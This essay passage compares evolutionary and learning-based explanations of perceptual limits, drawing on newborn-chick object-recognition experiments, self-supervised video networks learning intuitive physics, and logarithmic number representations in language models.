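Olaf Diettrich, who writes on evolutionary epistemology, gives instruments a larger role. He thinks the laws of nature that people perceive are products of inborn mental operations, and that instruments add new operations. If the inborn and added operations give the same result in either order, the instruments reinforce the classical picture of the world. If the order matters, people may need non-classical theories. This could explain why quantum theory seems so strange even though people can develop it, but the explanation depends on Diettrich's more controversial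 view of what natural laws are.

A simpler explanation from learning theory is that mathematics and instruments re-express the inputs. An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across and a galaxy about 10²¹, but the exponents, −10 and 21, are ordinary numbers. A physicist studying atoms reads measurements from a screen and writes symbols on a page, all of which are medium-sized objects. As with the neural networks given sines and cosines, re-expression can bring inputs from far outside the familiar range into it, provided the new form captures the right relation.

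These replies save the evolutionary account by limiting it to intuition. This limit makes the account more plausible but harder to test, unless its supporters specify what counts as intuition and how much practice someone may have had. For example, a physicist's quick and accurate guess about an electron might be an intuition or a calculation that has become automatic.

Dawkins suggests an experiment that researchers could try, in which children grow up playing computer games where balls pass through two slits as quantum particles do, or where fast objects contract as relativity predicts. He says he doesn't know whether this would give them an intuitive understanding of these effects. If it did, lack of experience would be the better explanation for most people's difficulty. If it failed after years of play, the evolutionary account would gain some support, though the game's design might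 also explain the failure.

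## Animals and networks given the same experience

Dawkins's experiment with computer games would be hard to control, because children see many things besides the games. Newborn chicks are easier to study. They can walk on their first day and don't need a parent, so researchers can control almost everything a chick sees from hatching onward and then train a network on images of the same surroundings.

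### Chicks that knew one object

In 2013, Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and moved each one to its own white chamber with two display screens. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual shape about 8 cm long that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on an object they see early in life, becoming attached to it and staying near it. Wood then showed the familiar shape on one screen and an unfamiliar shape on the other. He used 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new to the chick, and counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time with the familiar shape.

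The chicks recognised their shape from the new viewpoints, even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar shape did. In those cases, a learner that picked the image closest to its training images would have chosen the wrong screen. Wood concluded that newborn brains already contain powerful machinery for recognising objects, since a week with one object seems too little to learn from.

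In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee, Wood and colleagues (2024) tested whether this experience is too little. They rebuilt the chamber in a video-game engine and recorded up to 80,000 images from a camera on a simulated animal's head, which they estimate equals about four hours of a chick's life. They trained networks on the images without labels, froze them, and then trained a simple classifier on each network's output to tell the two shapes apart. The classifier learned from 11 viewpoint ranges and was tested on the twelfth.

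Networks trained with five standard methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, where guessing would score 50%. For the best method, accuracy rose with the number of images up to about 20,000 and then levelled off. Networks trained on head-camera video of adults' daily lives did no better overall than those trained in the chamber. The chamber had very few objects but gave thousands of views of them, and for this task having many views seems to have mattered more than having many objects.

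Unlike the chicks, the classifier received labelled images of both shapes from many sides. Its scores fell when it learned from one viewpoint range but stayed well above chance. Pandey and colleagues also ran a version without labels, in which the network reconstructed each image and a larger error counted as unfamiliarity. Four of the five networks had larger errors on the unfamiliar shape. The test statistics imply a difference of at most about a quarter of a standard deviation, so recognition without labels was real but weak.

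Agents that choose their own movements have done worse. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), such agents learned to stay near the object they grew up with, as chicks do. But they tended to recognise it only from familiar views, while almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones.

### What the networks had before training

Pandey and colleagues also tested untrained networks to measure how much the design contributed. Most of their networks were convolutional, which means they slide small filters across a picture.

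| Convolutional network | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

About 26 of the largest network's 30 points above chance came from its design and the classifier. A defender of inherited object recognition could argue that the design stands in for evolution. This objection applies less to the 4-layer network, which started near chance and still learned the task. Vision transformers, which have no built-in sliding filters, also matched or exceeded the chicks' performance, although they did somewhat worse than the convolutional networks.

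The training method for the 4-layer network and the transformers still had a built-in assumption that images arriving within about 300 milliseconds of each other show the same thing. This works because objects usually move slowly and smoothly, and chicks seem to depend on the same regularity. Pandey and colleagues cite experiments in which chicks raised with fast or jerky objects failed to recognise them from new viewpoints.

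The networks that learned from the order of images also did well and badly on roughly the same viewpoints as the chicks. All of these networks except one small transformer matched the average chick about as closely as individual chicks did. This is better evidence of a similar process than a similar total score would be, but Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the chicks and networks use the same visual features.

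### Chicks raised on line drawings

Some restrictions on experience do stop chicks from learning. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with line drawings of objects performed at chance after more than 100 hours with them, while chicks raised with shaded objects succeeded. The chicks raised with line drawings could still see the surfaces of the chamber's walls, floor and grain, so seeing surfaces in general was not enough.

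These chicks had the same kind of ancestry as the successful ones, so the difference came from experience. This is evidence against a finished, inherited ability to recognise objects, but chicks could still inherit a way of learning that relies on shaded surfaces. Every wild chick sees shaded surfaces, so there would have been no selection pressure to learn from outlines alone.

In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains*, Pandey, Wood and Wood trained networks in the line-drawing chambers to help explain why the chicks failed there. If a general-purpose network also fails, the drawings probably lack information that many learners need. If it succeeds, the limit is more likely to lie in the chick.

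### What agreement says about inheritance

Wood and his co-authors now think his original conclusion needs revision. They argue that chicks need to inherit only a general ability to learn from sequences of images, because the chamber supplies enough information for them to learn the rest. This is a good argument against the claim that the task requires inborn object features, but it doesn't prove that chicks lack them, since an animal can inherit something it could also have learned.

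Experience begins before hatching. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before an animal first sees, and Pandey and colleagues suggest that these waves might train the visual system, a possibility that *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) explores. If they do, a skill present at hatching could be partly learned, although the waves themselves would presumably be inherited.

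Samantha Wood (2026), another member of the group, argues that perceptual abilities can emerge when a flexible, general-purpose network is combined with a body suited to the task. A chick inherits eyes, legs and a tendency to follow what it imprints on, all of which affect what it sees. The simulated animal that collected the training images followed a programmed route and kept its gaze on the object as it crossed the chamber, so the researchers built in some of what a chick inherits.

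### Everyday physics learned from video

Babies tend to look longer at impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. Some psychologists attribute this to core knowledge, inherited systems for reasoning about objects, space and number. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could learn similar expectations from ordinary video.

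Their network, V-JEPA, learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It converts the video into more abstract numbers and predicts those numbers for the hidden part instead of the pixels, which lets it ignore unpredictable details. After training, the researchers gave it pairs of videos that differed only in whether an event was possible. They counted the network as correct on a pair if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video.

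V-JEPA scored 98%, 66% and 62% on three test sets, where guessing would score 50%. The table shows results on the second set for a smaller version of the network and an untrained network of the same design.

| Property | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall | 58.4% | 98.1% |
| Gravity | 55.3% | 74.9% |
| Hidden objects still exist | 54.1% | 70.7% |
| Objects follow continuous paths | 55.0% | 65.0% |
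| Inertia | 54.3% | 62.0% |

Training did not significantly improve the network's performance on collisions, on solid objects blocking one another, or on objects keeping their colour. Garrido and colleagues suggest that interactions between objects may be too rare in the training videos, which would be an effect of low data density, but they also mention the network's low frame rate and its short clips of three or four seconds as possible causes.

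V-JEPA scored over 70% on every property in the first test set after training on only 128 hours of instructional videos, although training repeated that footage about 2,000 times. The type of video mattered more than the amount. When the network trained only on short clips of particular hand movements, such as throwing something, it scored close to chance.

So a learner with no evolutionary history can acquire at least some expectations suited to everyday objects, though its design still contributes a good deal. A network that predicted pixels did barely better than untrained networks, as did two multimodal language models from 2024, though these systems also differed in their training data. Garrido and colleagues attribute V-JEPA's success mainly to predicting in an abstract space, which was its designers' choice. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) argues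 that video alone may not be enough.

The videos also reflect human evolution. People decided what to film and kept it in frame, so the videos over-represent objects of the sizes and speeds that people already attend to. This may make everyday physics easier to learn than it would be from a randomly placed camera, though it doesn't put core knowledge into the network.

The tests also involve ordinary events, so they don't show what V-JEPA would predict for a droplet or a galaxy. If the learning-theoretic account is right, real footage of an insect standing on water should produce a large error when the training videos contain nothing similar, and adding such footage to the training videos should reduce that error.

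### Why language models compress large numbers

*The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) notes that people tell 1 from 2 faster than 8 from 9. Psychologists often explain this by a mental number line on which large numbers sit closer together. Language models have a similar compression in their internal representations, even though they have no evolutionary history of estimating quantities.

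*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) measured the distances between representations of successive powers of ten in each of six models. These steps would all be equal on a logarithmic scale, while on a linear scale each would be ten times as long as the one before. Along the direction in which the representations varied most, each step was between 0.54 and 1.33 times as long as the previous one, so the spacing was close to logarithmic. Along a direction chosen to track the numbers' actual values, the ratio ranged from 1.15 to 14.9.

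Part of the compression may come from the length of the text. When the researchers replaced numbers with random letter strings of the same length, one model had a ratio of 0.53, almost the same as its 0.54 for numbers. Other models treated letters and numbers quite differently.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the distances between models' representations of all pairs of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the clearest layers of one Llama model, logarithmic spacing explained 83% to 88% of the variation in these distances, while even spacing explained 14% to 32%. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in every main layer of the models tested.

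A standard explanation is efficient coding, the idea that a system with limited precision should devote most of it to common values. Suppose the space a model gives to each number is proportional to how often that number occurs, and n occurs in proportion to 1/n. The position of n on the line is then

1/1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is close to the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, derive a logarithmic code from the same 1/n frequencies. They present it as what an ideal system would do, and say that real models follow it only partly.

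Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in web text and found that their frequency falls in proportion to 1/n^0.77. Under the simple rule above, position would then grow roughly as n^0.23, and each step between powers of ten would be about 1.7 times as long as the last. The fitted exponent in the models was about 0.01, which makes the steps almost equal. The simple rule therefore predicts compression, but less than the models show. Cacioli suggests that models may compress numbers further because numbers must share space with everything else the models represent.

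Several findings suggest that the words around a number matter as well as its frequency. Cacioli chose 26 nouns whose frequencies matched those of the numbers, and the distances between the nouns followed their meanings rather than their frequencies. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derived the arrangement of months and years in models from how often such words occur together, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). The arrangement remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months.

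*Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes a more direct intervention, which swapped the numbers between training passages. This kept the usual sequences of numbers but broke their links with the surrounding words. A probe's score for reading a number's place in a repeating cycle of ten fell from 85.4 to 28.8. This is causal evidence that context shapes number representations, but it concerns repeating patterns rather than compression.

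The few tests that directly compare common and rare quantities give little support to frequency as an explanation. *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents* (2026) varied how often agents saw the quantities 1 to 5 and found no clear effect on the complexity of their messages. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers in models that turn text into vectors, although it inferred frequency from the models' own number vectors. Neither study measured compression over a wide range of quantities. Cacioli acknowledges that the evidence for efficient coding is correlational, and that a proper test would train models on text with altered number frequencies.

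In people and animals, the noise in an estimate grows roughly in proportion to the quantity, a pattern the models also lack. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how much each number's representation varied across five sentences and found less variation for larger numbers. In one Llama model, the trend implies that variation along the direction that tracks size is about a quarter as large at 1,000 as at 1. Common numbers appear in more varied contexts, which may explain the trend. Variation between sentences isn't the same as random noise, so the comparison with brains is loose.

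Compressed spacing also does not guarantee that a model can compare quantities. In Cacioli's tests of phrases such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", two numbers had to differ by about 20% before the Llama model reliably chose the larger, a threshold within the human range. A Mistral model with similar spacing scored 50% on plain digits, the same as guessing. Both models also did no better than guessing when comparing durations and distances, though the difficulty may have been converting between units.

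The frequency of numbers in text therefore plausibly contributes to the compression, but nobody has shown that it is enough to produce it. Even if it is, people mention small quantities more often partly because of what they notice and need, so a model could learn a human bias from the text without having that bias built in.

### What each account explains

The table sets the two accounts side by side. "Argument alone" marks claims that no experiment described so far has tested.

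| Question | Learning-theoretic account | Evolutionary account |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the range lie? | In the learner's own examples. Sun and colleagues made storm forecasts level off earlier by removing strong storms from the training data. | In ancestral conditions. Cooper, Bennett and Lenski found that bacteria kept at 37 °C tended to lose growth at 20 °C and above 40 °C. |
| Why does error grow? | Examples no longer constrain the fit. Xu and colleagues showed how ReLU networks then become straight. | Selection neither builds nor maintains what is rarely useful. Dawkins applies this to minds by argument alone, and trade-offs explained the bacteria better. |
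| In which direction? | It depends on the learner. Jazayeri and Shadlen found a pull toward the middle, while DeLosh and colleagues found straight continuations. | There is no general prediction. Enquist and Arak's simulated selection produced stronger responses to exaggerated signals. |
| What does the learner assume beyond its data? | Researchers can measure the assumption without knowing its origin, as Pandey and colleagues did with untrained networks. | Selection supplied it. Kouvaris and colleagues showed this in simulation, but Lorenz's claim about human ideas of space is argument alone. |
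| Why may costly errors be corrected first? | The loss may give them more weight. Kang, Setlur and colleagues used a penalty for wrong answers to make a network decline unfamiliar images. That costly errors are corrected first is argument alone. | Severe harm can make up for rarity, according to the formula for mutation and selection. Argument alone. |
| What does new data change? | The individual. Hasson and colleagues' network became accurate in the outer region after retraining on examples from it. | The population, over generations. Bennett and Lenski's bacteria adapted to 20 °C over 2,000 generations. |

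The accounts of how errors are penalised differ mainly in what sets the penalty. A programmer can penalise a network for any mistake, but natural selection acts on an animal's mistakes only when they affect reproduction.

The learning-theoretic and evolutionary accounts make the same predictions about atoms and galaxies, and differ only when experience and ancestry vary separately. The learning-theoretic account predicts that animals of one species will have different limits if they grow up with different data. The evolutionary account predicts that some differences between species will remain when their data are the same.

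Comparing a chick with a network doesn't isolate the effect of ancestry, because the two also differ in body, design and method of learning. Comparing two bird species raised in identical chambers would isolate it better. To test limits of size, researchers could raise some chicks with only very small objects and others with only large ones, then test both groups on the whole range. If each group did best near the sizes it grew up with, learning would explain the limit. If both did best with hen-sized objects, inheritance would be the better explanation.

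An animal can't learn by trial and error to avoid a danger that always kills, because it doesn't survive the first mistake. It might learn by watching others or from a milder version of the danger. If an animal raised without either avoids the danger at its first encounter, the response more likely comes from natural selection than from learning.
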